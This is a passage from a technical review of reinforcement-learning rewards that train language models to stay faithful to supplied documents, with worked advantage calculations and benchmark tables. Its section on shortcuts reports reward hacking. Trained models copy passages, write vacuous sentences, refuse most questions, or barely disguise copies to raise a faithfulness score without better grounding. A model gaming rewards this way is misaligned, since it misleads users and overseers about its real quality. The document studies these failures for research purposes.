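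The model therefore writes 140,000 rollouts. The learning rate and KL weight are the same as in DeepSeekMath, but DeepSeekMath samples 64 answers per question instead of seven. If a model gives the document's answer 1% of the time, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing it, compared with 7% for a group of seven. But 64 rollouts take about nine times as much compute, and the puzzle experiments suggest that, for a fixed amount of compute, it is better to sample more groups than larger ones.

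The temperature must be above 0, because otherwise all seven rollouts would be identical and every advantage would be zero. The input limit is sufficient for CANOE's short passages, but it prevents training on documents as long as a full contract.

At the end of training, the short answers matched the key 70.3% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 64.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 83.5% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some of the other answers were presumably wrong, but some may have been correct and just worded differently from the key, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte". If all seven rollouts contain "Napoleon", the item is wasted but does little harm. If only one contains the full name, it gets an advantage of +2.45, and the model learns to write longer names, which has nothing to do with faithfulness.

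Si and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B with ordinary GRPO, without the reward for long answers. Its average score on short-answer tests rose 24.2 points by exact match and 14.7 by containment, but its long answers collapsed into copied fragments.

### Whether reward teaches more than imitation

A trainer could use the same items for supervised fine-tuning, with "Lyon" as the target. One reason to prefer reinforcement learning is that imitation may mainly teach the format. Suppose the model would have replied, "The passage names Lyon as the capital." That reply already uses the right source, but fine-tuning still pushes the model towards the single word "Lyon" because the target is worded differently.

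GRPO scores each reply relative to the others in its group. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so in the worked example the three "Lyon" rollouts have a total advantage of 3.46 and the four "Paris" rollouts have a total of −3.46. If all seven begin with "According to the passage", the advantages cancel for that phrase, and it becomes neither more nor less likely. The update acts on the differences between successful and unsuccessful rollouts, and in a knowledge conflict the main difference should be the source of the answer.

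The argument fails if successful replies also share a format. Exact match, for instance, also rewards brevity. In Chaudhry's counting task, a reward for format alone raised the accuracy of randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%, but lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 63.7% when the model always chose its most probable token. A higher score after reinforcement learning can therefore come from better formatting.

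Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that reinforcement learning preserves a model's style. A chat model with 13 billion parameters still answered in sentences such as "In 1952, Australia II won the America's Cup" after reinforcement learning, but replied "1952" after supervised fine-tuning. Human evaluators compared responses to 40 questions from versions of the 7-billion-parameter chat model and found the reinforcement-learning version closer to the original in style, although some of its answers were also bare names and dates. The two methods produced comparable scores on the altered passages, so reinforcement learning preserved style better without making the model much more likely to follow the document.

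Chaudhry's main experiment removes most of the difference in style. One version of the model imitated its own correct answers, and the other used GRPO on the same problems with the same scoring rule. GRPO was 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate on new problems. On the set with the 10.9-point gap, three rounds of imitation, each using fresh samples from the improving model, narrowed the gap by 3.2 points. GRPO therefore does more than keep the model's own style, perhaps because it also learns from failed answers. It mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and did not enable it to solve new kinds of problem. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 98.0% and the GRPO versions about 96%. The experiment covered only one model and one counting task, with no documents.

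Gupta and Gupta (2026) provide the strongest contrary evidence on documents in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using five versions of GRPO, then gave it false passages about facts it knew and measured how often it chose the passage's answer over the memorized one. Before this training, the model chose the passage's answer in 55.8% of the cases where it gave one of the two answers.

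Four of the five versions used questions with true passages. The simplest of these rewarded correct answers and raised the score on the training task from 0.442 to 0.563. Over four runs, it increased the model's preference for the document by an average of only 0.6 percentage points. The small gain is understandable, since a model can earn that reward without preferring the document to its memory. The fifth version directly rewarded the answer given in a false passage, as CANOE does, but the model's preference for the document rose by only 0.8 points in a single run. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on conflicting passages both produced larger gains.

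Gupta and Gupta tested whether the document's answer was too rare among the rollouts by first using supervised training to make it more common. GRPO then added only 0.1 points, so more frequent success was not enough in this case, although the puzzle experiments might suggest otherwise.

Gupta and Gupta limit their conclusion to the recipes they tested and exclude methods such as CANOE, which use synthetic tasks and specially designed rewards. CANOE also used larger models and 10,000 items, compared with Gupta and Gupta's pool of 1,500. Si and colleagues fine-tuned a model on CANOE's items and got weaker results than CANOE, but CANOE also had the reward for long answers. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on source preference, an experiment would need to use the same model and passages for every method and score answers regardless of format.

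## Rewarding long answers

Training a model only on short answers can ruin its long ones. Si and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with ordinary GRPO, then asked it to summarize an article about friends who rescued a struggling comedy club. It wrote "Comedy clubs". Asked for the type and definition of a dance, it wrote "Ballet". GPT-4o gave its long answers an average quality score of 23.5, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with the full method. Si and colleagues report no FaithScore for this model because fragments such as "Comedy clubs" contain no claims to check.

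Every answer key is a short name, so a bare name always scored at least as well as a full sentence. The model's habit of answering briefly then carried over to requests that need several sentences. The full method therefore uses the same short-answer items to score long answers.

### Two answers in one output

CANOE's version of GRPO, called Dual-GRPO, scores both the long and the short answer in the model's output. It adds a proxy reward for the long answer to the points for accuracy and format:

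R = R_accuracy + R_proxy + R_format.

Like the other two scores, the proxy reward is either 0 or 1. A program replaces the passage in the prompt with the long answer and asks the model the same question again. The reward is 1 if the model's new short answer matches the key.

Here are two rollouts for the passage that names Lyon as the capital of France:

| | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | According to the passage, Lyon is the capital of France. | The passage describes France and names its capital. |
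| Short answer | Lyon | Lyon |
| New answer, from the long answer alone | Lyon | Paris |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy | 1 | 0 |
| Format | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

Without the proxy reward, rollouts A and B would both earn 2 points. In a group of seven with four rollouts like A and three like B, every reward would then be the same, and the model would learn nothing from the group. With the proxy reward, each rollout like A has an advantage of +0.87 and each rollout like B has an advantage of −1.15. The update therefore favours long answers that state the key, even when every short answer is already right.

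Because the scores are added, the two answers don't have to agree. A rollout with "Lyon" in its long answer and "Paris" as its short answer also earns 2 points.

### What the proxy reward misses

Si and colleagues argue that if a long answer leads the model to the right short answer, it must be faithful to the context, easy to understand and relevant to the question. But this proxy reward shows only that the long answer conveys the key, not that the document supports the rest of it. For example, if the model writes "The capital of France is Lyon, which replaced Paris in 1947," the rollout earns all 3 points because the model can still find "Lyon" in the sentence, even though the passage never mentions 1947. The single word "Lyon" would also earn all 3 points, as would a copy of the whole passage. A different reward, Authored-Sentence Credit, targets such copying.

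It also works better on items whose passages contradict what the model remembers. Rollout B loses the point because the model answers "Paris" from memory. If the passage had named Paris, the same empty long answer would probably have earned the point, since the model can recall that fact without help. So the false passages in CANOE's training data are useful for long answers as well as short ones.

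Errors can also arise because the model in training acts as its own judge. Early on, it may read a good long answer about Lyon and still reply "Paris", so that rollout loses a point. Such errors should become rarer as the model learns to follow the text in its prompt. The extra question adds one short generation to each of the 140,000 rollouts.

At the end of training, 66.1% of the Llama model's long answers earned the proxy reward, compared with 63.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.5% for the 14-billion one. Each model's rate was 0.7 to 7 points below its accuracy rate. Si and colleagues take the gradual rise of both rewards as a sign that the models did not exploit flaws in the scoring. This is weak evidence, because the reward would also rise if the models were exploiting such flaws.

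In early experiments, they also tried rewarding the model for longer long answers, to discourage it from copying the passage. This did not significantly change performance on the tasks, and they published no figures. A length reward would not stop the model from inventing details, and might encourage it to.

The rise in the Llama model's FaithScore from 66.6 to 74.6 is better evidence because MiniCheck was not used in training. About a quarter of the long answers still failed.

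One published example shows that the remaining cases are hard to judge. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the original Qwen model replied that the passages don't specify this. The CANOE model cited a sitcom character who shouts "Opa!" while breaking plates, and suggested the word might be common at Greek festivities. Si and colleagues mark the first reply as wrong and the second as right, but a stricter reader might prefer the first.

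The gap between 23.5 and 79.7 in quality also doesn't measure the effect of the proxy reward alone, because the two runs used different system prompts. Only the Dual-GRPO prompt asks for a long answer as well as a short one, and asking for both might have prevented much of the collapse. A run with both answers but no proxy reward would show how much the reward adds, but Si and colleagues do not report one.

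### Paying for support and for good writing

A more direct approach is to reward a long answer when a checker finds that the document supports it. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a summarizer for writing summaries that follow from the article. They checked this with a textual entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, so they needed no human-written summary for comparison. They also examined a likely drawback, which is that more consistent summaries may contain less information or copy more of the article.

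HARPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, tries to avoid that price by also rewarding good writing. Their trained judge marks any unsupported stretches of text and compares the response with a reference answer for qualities such as helpfulness and originality. The reward is

R = 1 + W, if the judge marks nothing

R = −(length of marked text / length of response), otherwise,

where W is the writing score. A response with a tenth of its text marked gets −0.1, however well it reads. Good writing therefore can't make up for an unsupported claim, as it could if the trainer averaged the two scores.

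The training data consisted of 2,217 summarization tasks, 1,452 questions and 3,000 creative-writing prompts. Yu and colleagues began with 95% creative prompts and gradually reduced the share to 5%. They compared several rewards on Qwen3-4B, measuring unsupported content in summaries of 831 documents from Vectara's leaderboard:

| Reward | Summaries with unsupported content | Creative writing | General requests |
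|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.34% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Support only | 0.72% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two | 3.73% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Rewarding only support gave the lowest share of summaries with unsupported content, but it roughly halved the scores for creative writing and general requests and made responses shorter. Rewarding only writing more than tripled the share of summaries with unsupported content. HARPO kept most of the gain in support without these losses.

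The order of the data mattered as much as the reward. When Yu and colleagues used HARPO's reward but mixed the data at random, the judge found unsupported content in 4.09% of the summaries, slightly more than with the averaged reward. When they put the creative prompts last, the figure was 9.64%. They ran each experiment only once, and the same judge supplied the reward and measured the result. If the judge misses an invented claim, the response also receives the writing score.

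### Finding the wrong words

HARPO gives each response a single score, although most of the response may be right. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a set of financial questions called FinLLM-Eval, an average of only 2.8% of the tokens in a Qwen3-8B response were unsupported, but 94.7% of the groups of eight responses included at least one response with an error. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so one wrong figure in a financial report can make all the correct figures less probable too.

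BALTO assigns an advantage to each token separately. A large model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts the factual claims from a response, checks them against the document and identifies the words that make a claim wrong. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it might mark only "11.4%". The advantages are

−1 for a token that makes a claim wrong

N⁻/N⁺ for a token in a supported claim

0 for any other token,

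where N⁻ is the number of wrong tokens in the response and N⁺ the number of supported ones. If a response has 4 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.1. The positive and negative advantages cancel, so the update moves probability from the error to the supported text and doesn't suppress the whole response. A response without errors has no effect on training, which removes the incentive to pad answers with safe facts.

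Li, Guo and colleagues state that the advantages always lie between −1 and 1. Their formula guarantees this only if a response has at least as many supported tokens as wrong ones. In a response with 10 wrong tokens and 2 supported ones, each supported token would get an advantage of +5. Such responses are probably rare in their data, where errors are short.

On RAGTruth, BALTO raised the share of Qwen3-8B's responses without unsupported claims from 40.4% to 98.4%. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for the proportion of correct claims raised it to 92.0%. BALTO scored lower than ordinary GRPO on informativeness, 71.1% to 73.8%, which measures whether a response keeps enough of the information in the original model's response.

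The combined score is faithfulness multiplied by informativeness. BALTO had the highest combined score of any training method on all three benchmarks, with both the 8-billion and the 4-billion-parameter model. But the untrained 4-billion model scored higher than the BALTO-trained version on two of them, with 62.2 against 53.3 on RAGTruth and 57.1 against 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. The comparison somewhat favours the untrained model, since its own responses set the standard for informativeness. Even so, BALTO made the smaller model more faithful partly by training it to leave things out.

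The method also depends on accurate labels. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion model on FinLLM-Eval, where its combined score was 53.6:

- When they let 20% of the wrong tokens go unpunished, the score fell to 48.7.
- When they penalized every word of a false claim, it fell to 38.6.
- When they labelled 20% of the supported tokens as wrong, it fell to 33.2.

False alarms therefore do much more harm than missed errors. Human annotators checked the large model's work on 90 samples and agreed that 81.3% of the claims it had flagged were unsupported. The other 18.7% were false alarms, though these probably make up far less than 20% of all supported text.

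DeepSeek-V3.2 judged BALTO's responses against those of three other reinforcement-learning methods on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The other methods won fewer than half of the comparisons in 11 of 12 cases. Because DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't supply the training labels, this result is better evidence of overall quality than the combined score.

### Measuring how much the evidence matters

A trainer can also score grounding without a checker, by measuring how much the evidence changes the probability of the answer. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, give the model a question and a set of documents, some of which support the answer. After the model has written a response *y*, they compute its probability with all the documents present. They then remove each supporting document in turn, and use the removal that lowers the probability most:

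E(y) = log P(y | q, D) − min log P(y | q, D without d),

where *q* is the question, D the full set of documents and *d* a supporting document. E(y) is large if the model would have been unlikely to write the response without that document.

Suppose the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 80% with the false passage about France and 0.1% without it. Then E is log(0.8/0.001), or 6.7. If "Paris" has a probability of 20% with the passage and 95% without it, E is −1.6. The reward for a response of T tokens is

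R = E(y)/√T if E(y) exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise,

so "Lyon" earns a large reward and "Paris" earns nothing.

Dividing by √T controls response length. Without this division, the model quickly learned to repeat itself until it reached the output limit, because each additional token from the documents could raise E. Dividing by T instead hindered learning and kept response length static. With √T, responses grew longer at first, and then their length stabilized.

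This reward treats an invented detail differently than a checker would. A 16-token answer with an E of 8 has a reward of 8/4 = 2. If the model adds 9 invented tokens that are just as probable without the evidence, the reward falls to 8/5 = 1.6. But it falls by the same amount if the 9 tokens state a fact that the document supports and the model had already learned. An invention can even raise the reward if the document makes it more plausible. For example, the claim that Lyon replaced Paris in 1947 is much more likely in a response to the false passage than in one written without it.

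Another weakness Tan and colleagues identify is that the model may faithfully repeat an error in a document. They therefore also rescale the reward to between 0 and 1 within each group and multiply it by a score for whether the response contains the known right answer. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however closely it follows the evidence.

The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require facts from several documents, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on questions from a remaining pool of about 10,000. They measured faithfulness with PRGB, a benchmark that replaces facts with placeholders so that memory helps little. When the 8-billion-parameter model reasoned before answering, its accuracy was 84.7% after fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning raised this to 86.7% with a reward for correct answers, 88.1% with the likelihood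 reward and 89.4% with both. When the model answered directly, the likelihood reward and the reward for correct answers both gave 76.6%.

On PRGB, the lead over the reward for correct answers exceeded 3 points only for the 30-billion-parameter model when it reasoned before answering (89.5% against 85.9%), although Tan and colleagues describe a lead that large in every comparison. In one comparison, adding the two rewards gave a higher PRGB score than multiplying them (80.0% against 79.3%), but multiplying did better on a broader set of questions.

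The final model answered 83.8% of questions correctly with documents and 27.9% without them. The gap of 55.9 points measures how much it depended on the documents. For Qwen's own instruction-tuned 30-billion-parameter model, the gap was 42.9 points, and its accuracy without documents was similar. So the training improved the use of documents without adding much knowledge. But all these tests measure only whether the final answer is right, not whether the sentences around it contain fewer unsupported claims.

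### Checking the reasoning as well

Besides the long answer, CANOE's model writes out its reasoning, and none of the three rewards checks whether the passage supports that reasoning. If the short answer is right, GRPO reinforces every reasoning step before it, including any that the model made up.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) introduces a benchmark for finding reasoning steps that are unfaithful to the provided documents. A step counts as faithful if the documents state it or if it follows logically from them. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 pieces of reasoning by ten models. Of the pieces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This rate may differ in ordinary use because the researchers chose cases on which automated judges had disagreed.

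The answer to one question is the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The passages give the team's name, IF Brommapojkarna, but don't explicitly give the location of its headquarters. Qwen3.5-27B gave the right airport by using a fact from memory that no passage mentions, that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. Rewarding only the answer would strengthen this use of memory.

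Pham, Le and Luu then trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO. One version received a reward for the overlap between the words of its answer and those of the right answer. The other also received a process reward, meaning a reward for the reasoning itself, equal to the share of faithful steps. A 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on labelled reasoning judged the steps. Qwen3.5-27B then measured the faithfulness of the trained models' reasoning:

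| Model size | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest model's answer score on questions about several documents rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but its reasoning became less faithful. Faithfulness fell less in the 8-billion-parameter model and did not fall in the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding the step reward improved both the answers and the reasoning at every size, but only the smallest model became much more faithful than its original version.

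A Gemma model, used as a second judge, gave similar results. But models from the same two families as these judges labelled the data used to train the step judge, so the measurement isn't fully independent of the reward. A model could also raise its share of faithful steps by adding safe ones, just as it can with supported sentences.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the size of the update for each step. A verifier checks whether the step draws only on the evidence needed for the question. If the rollout has a positive advantage, supported steps get all of it and unsupported steps get only a fraction, α. If the advantage is negative, unsupported steps get all of it and supported steps get the fraction. With α = 0.2 and an advantage of −1, for example, a supported step in a failed answer gets −0.2 instead of −1, so the model is less likely to unlearn it.

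The underlying reward depends on how often the model was right and wrong before training. The reward for a correct answer equals the original model's rate of wrong answers, the penalty for a wrong answer equals that model's rate of correct ones, and an unnecessary refusal gets 0. If the original model was right 60% of the time and wrong 30% of the time, a correct answer gets 0.3 and a wrong one gets −0.6. Guessing then has a positive expected reward only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

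Gui and colleagues report that, on three sets of multi-step questions, their method's rate of wrong answers was 4.7 points lower and its rate of correct answers 1.6 points higher than those of earlier methods with verifiable rewards. The proportion of faithful steps rose by 31.1%. Their theory assumes that each question has only one set of necessary evidence, so the verifier may reject a sound argument that uses other facts from the documents.

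*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses the name FaithRL for a different method, designed for small models. It scores individual sentences of the reasoning and samples new continuations from truncated reasoning, so training can compare rollouts that begin the same way and diverge later. CRAFT, introduced in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), has the model write its reasoning in a fixed structure that a machine can audit. It combines two rewards in GRPO and keeps the set of passages fixed, so training focuses on how the model uses evidence rather than how it searches for it.

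For a developer who has answer keys but no reliable checker, CANOE's proxy reward is the easiest place to start. Checking individual claims takes more work, which is easier to justify when invented details are the main concern, as in medical or legal summaries.

| Reward | Extra cost in training | Need for a checker | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANOE's proxy reward | One short generation per rollout | None, but needs an answer key | Invented claims next to the right answer |
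| Entailment | One check per summary | Yes | Summaries that say little or copy the article |
| HARPO | A judge's reading of each response and a comparison with a reference answer | Yes, trained on human labels | Errors that the judge misses |
| BALTO | A large model's extraction and checking of every claim | Yes, accurate to the word | Information that the response leaves out |
| CTRL-RAG | Extra probability calculations, one for each supporting document | None, but needs labelled supporting documents | False documents, and inventions that the evidence makes plausible |
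| GRACE's step reward | A judge's reading of each step | Yes | Safe steps added to raise the share |
| Gui and colleagues' FaithRL | A verifier's reading of each step | Yes, with labelled evidence | Sound reasoning from other evidence |

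## Shortcuts that raise the reward without better grounding

If a reward counts supported sentences, a model can raise its score by copying sentences from the document. Pham and colleagues studied this shortcut in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. When they trained models on a common reward, the share of sentences that a checker finds supported, the models learned to copy. The usual remedies led to uninformative sentences and refusals instead.

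They prompted the model to answer in its own words, so copying went against the instructions. Some tasks allow copying, and other researchers train models to do it on purpose.

### Copied, authored and vacuous sentences

Suppose a lease contains the sentence "The tenant shall give the landlord two months' notice in writing", and a user asks about the tenant's duties. A model could reply with any of these sentences:

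- "The tenant shall give the landlord two months' notice" is copied. A program looks for runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and a sentence counts as copied if such runs cover at least half of its words.
- "You have to write to your landlord two months before you leave" is authored, which means only that it isn't copied.
- "The tenant has duties" is vacuous, because the question alone supports it.

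A sentence that the model writes in its own words is grounded if the passages support it and the question alone does not. Only grounded sentences show that the model can restate the evidence without distorting it.

### Why copying raises the reward

Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, s_c the share of those copied sentences that the checker finds supported, and s_a the same share for authored sentences. The reward is the average of the two support rates, weighted by how many sentences of each kind the answer contains:

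R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

If copied sentences pass the checker more often than authored ones, the reward rises with ρ, the share of sentences that are copied. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, about 85% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences and 96% of its copied ones passed before training. Copied sentences can still fail because up to half of their words may be the model's own. With s_a = 0.85 and s_c = 0.96, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.7 lifts the reward from 0.872 to 0.927 without making authored sentences more reliable.

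Pham and colleagues found that sentences the model wrote itself failed the check between 1.8 and 8.1 times as often as copied ones, across all four of their models and all four question sets. Human labels show the same pattern, so the gap is not simply due to bias in the checker. In RAGTruth, annotators found errors in 13.7% of sentences in the tenth with the least copying and 0.6% in the tenth with the most. Copying makes an answer more faithful without improving the sentences the model writes itself.

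### What happened in training

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise this reward in several ways and tested each version on ASQA. All figures except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
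| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

Under plain GRPO, the reward rose by almost 12 points while the answers became much less useful. The model copied nearly three quarters of its words, and 81% of its answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. The answers also became far shorter, much like CANOE's one-phrase summaries. Copying can't explain the whole rise, because at the original support rates even a fully copied answer would score only 96%. Shorter answers also gave the checker less to reject.

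Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut from the same training. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8%, but the replies contained only 0.5% of the expected answers. The share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so measuring only copying would have suggested an improvement.

The KL penalty, with CANOE's weight of 0.04, kept Qwen's copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled, and the model wrote shorter answers with more vacuous sentences. On the two hardest question sets, both held out of training, the 9-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models refused 44% to 76% of the questions.

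A heavier penalty would probably not solve the problem. In theory, training with a KL penalty of weight β leads to a model with the probabilities

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the original model's probability of answer *y*. Suppose a copied answer earns 0.1 more than an authored one. With β = 0.04, training makes the copied answer about 12 times more probable relative to the authored one. With β = 0.4, the factor is only 1.28, but an authored answer that earns 0.1 more because it is better grounded also gains only this much. The penalty weakens the shortcut and the intended behaviour equally.

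The copy penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the share of copied words. Pham and colleagues set its size to cancel the average benefit of copying. The model then refused almost two thirds of the questions, replying that the passages don't contain the answer. Such a reply copies nothing and makes no claim about the subject. The checker must have accepted most of these refusals, since the reward was still 92%.

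DPO on pairs of answers ranked by the same reward also increased copying. The copied share rose from 38.8% to 44.9% even when the two answers in each pair copied almost equally. One likely reason is that the checker also accepts close paraphrases more often than loose ones. It accepted 91.4% of the authored sentences that most resembled a source sentence and 74.8% of those that least resembled one.

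Rewarding reasoning steps can also encourage padding. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, small models that earned a reward for each supported step began to write correct steps that added nothing. To discourage this, the method compares each step with the most similar earlier one. A step counts as redundant if the checker accepts it and it means nearly the same thing as the earlier step, and the penalty grows each time the model returns to the same point. A separate penalty covers repeated strings of words.

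For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the penalty for redundant steps lowered the average accuracy score from 62.3 to 61.1 and the share of faithful answers from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing the penalty for repeated strings did more harm, lowering the accuracy score to 54.7 and the share of faithful answers to 74.1%.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it can't favor a grounded sentence over a copied one in the same answer. Pham and colleagues measured this on samples from the original models. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 75.5% of the grounded ones, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

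Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- It is not copied.
- The question alone does not support it.
- The passages support it, with a checker score *p* above 0.5.

The credit for a sentence that passes is

r = 1 − ln(p)/ln(0.5),

and any other sentence earns 0. A score of 0.5 would give no credit, 0.75 gives 0.58, 0.9 gives 0.85 and 1 gives 1. The model therefore gains by writing sentences that are clearly supported instead of ones that barely pass.

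ASC then calculates advantages as GRPO does, but it compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers sampled for the same question. For a smaller example, take two answers of three sentences each. Answer A has two grounded sentences and a copied one that the checker accepts. Answer B has two grounded sentences and an unsupported one. If every grounded sentence earns the full credit of 1, the advantages are:

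| Sentence | Ordinary GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, in answer A | +1 | +0.71 |
| Copied, in answer A | +1 | −1.41 |
| Grounded, in answer B | −1 | +0.71 |
| Unsupported, in answer B | −1 | −1.41 |

Ordinary GRPO makes the copied sentence more probable and the grounded sentences in answer B less probable. It would also reward the model for deleting the unsupported sentence without writing anything better. ASC makes all four grounded sentences more probable and the other two less probable.

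An uncredited sentence can never have a positive advantage, because its credit is 0, the lowest possible value, and the group's average can't be lower than that. Its advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit, and 0 otherwise. An uncredited sentence can still become more probable indirectly, because an update that favours one sentence can also change the probability of others.

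### How well it worked

Pham and colleagues trained four models and tested each on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences, by a median of 38%, and increased the number of supported authored sentences per answer, by a median of 46%. In every combination, the model also copied less, wrote a smaller share of vacuous sentences and refused less often than before training.

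They also tested a simpler reward that scores each sentence for support but doesn't check for copying or vacuity. These are averages over the five question sets:

| Model | Authored error rate: original | Simple sentence reward | ASC | Supported authored sentences per answer: original | Simple sentence reward | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
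| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 10.7% | 10.9% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 14.7% | 16.1% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The simple reward gave a lower error rate than ASC on three of the four models, but it increased copying in every combination. ASC's clearer advantage is that the models trained with it wrote more supported sentences of their own. Pham and colleagues exclude a method from the ranking on any question set where it leads to a shortcut, which they define as a rise of more than 3 percentage points in copying, vacuous sentences or refusals, or a fall in length of more than 15%. By this rule, ASC had the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. With a margin of 10 points instead of 3, it had the lowest in only 8, so a developer who doesn't mind copying has less reason to choose ASC.

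With only the copy test removed from ASC, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33.3% of its words on average, compared with 22.2% under full ASC and 28.1% before training. With only the vacuity test removed, its error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

For each of 250 questions from ELI5, a set of requests for explanations, human annotators checked one random authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one after ASC. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. This is a relative drop of about 25%, compared with 38% when the automatic judge, Gemma, scored the same model and question set. The improvement is real, but it may be smaller than the main figures suggest.

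Overall answer quality improved less clearly than the error rate. Two language models rated ASC's answers about equal to the original models' answers, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and had no overall preference in the rest.

ASC also has no reward for declining to answer, so training with it makes models answer more often, even when they shouldn't. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused because the passages lacked the answer. In comparisons on 181 such questions, Gemma mostly chose the refusal, and ASC's win rate was 32.3%.

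None of the three tests checks whether a sentence answers the question. When asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, a model trained with ASC correctly explained the state and federal rules, then added a sentence about choosing between a single payment and an annuity. That sentence could earn credit because the passage supports it. The model could also earn credit for repeating a supported claim in new words, which the redundancy penalty in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* is meant to catch.

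A model could also exploit the copy test by changing just enough words to stay below the limit. Pham and colleagues looked for this and found that sentences just below the limit made up 9.2% of ASC's authored sentences, down from 11.3% before training. They trained no model above 9 billion parameters, and a larger one may disguise copies better.

### Copying on purpose

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, make the opposite case. They compared six models' responses in RAGTruth and found that the models that copied more tended to have fewer unsupported passages in their answers. They concluded that copying could teach a model to trust the document, and designed three prompts to produce answers with a lot of copied text:

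- CP-Order has the model extract relevant sentences word for word and put them in a sensible order.
- CP-Link also lets it write transitions of up to 15 words between them.
- CP-Refine has the model draft an answer and revise it after comments from a reviewer, which is also a language model, for up to five rounds.

To build training data, they generated answers to 365 questions with these prompts and three ordinary ones. Automatic filters removed answers that were unfaithful, irrelevant, awkward or copied too little text, and a language model ranked the rest. If a question had an answer key, they appended the correct answer to the best copying response and wrong answers to the other copying responses. They used DPO to train three models to prefer the best response, with about five pairs per question, and called the result CopyPasteLLM.

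The test questions were multiple-choice, and the passages were false. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Training items | FaithEval | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, several steps | ConFiQA, every step false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use only the context | – | 67.1% | 51.5% | 53.3% | 37.3% |
| CANOE | 10,000 | 71.4% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 64.5% |
| Context-DPO | 18,000 | 80.2% | 88.9% | 88.4% | 92.1% |
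| CopyPasteLLM | 365 | 92.8% | 83.6% | 80.9% | 86.8% |

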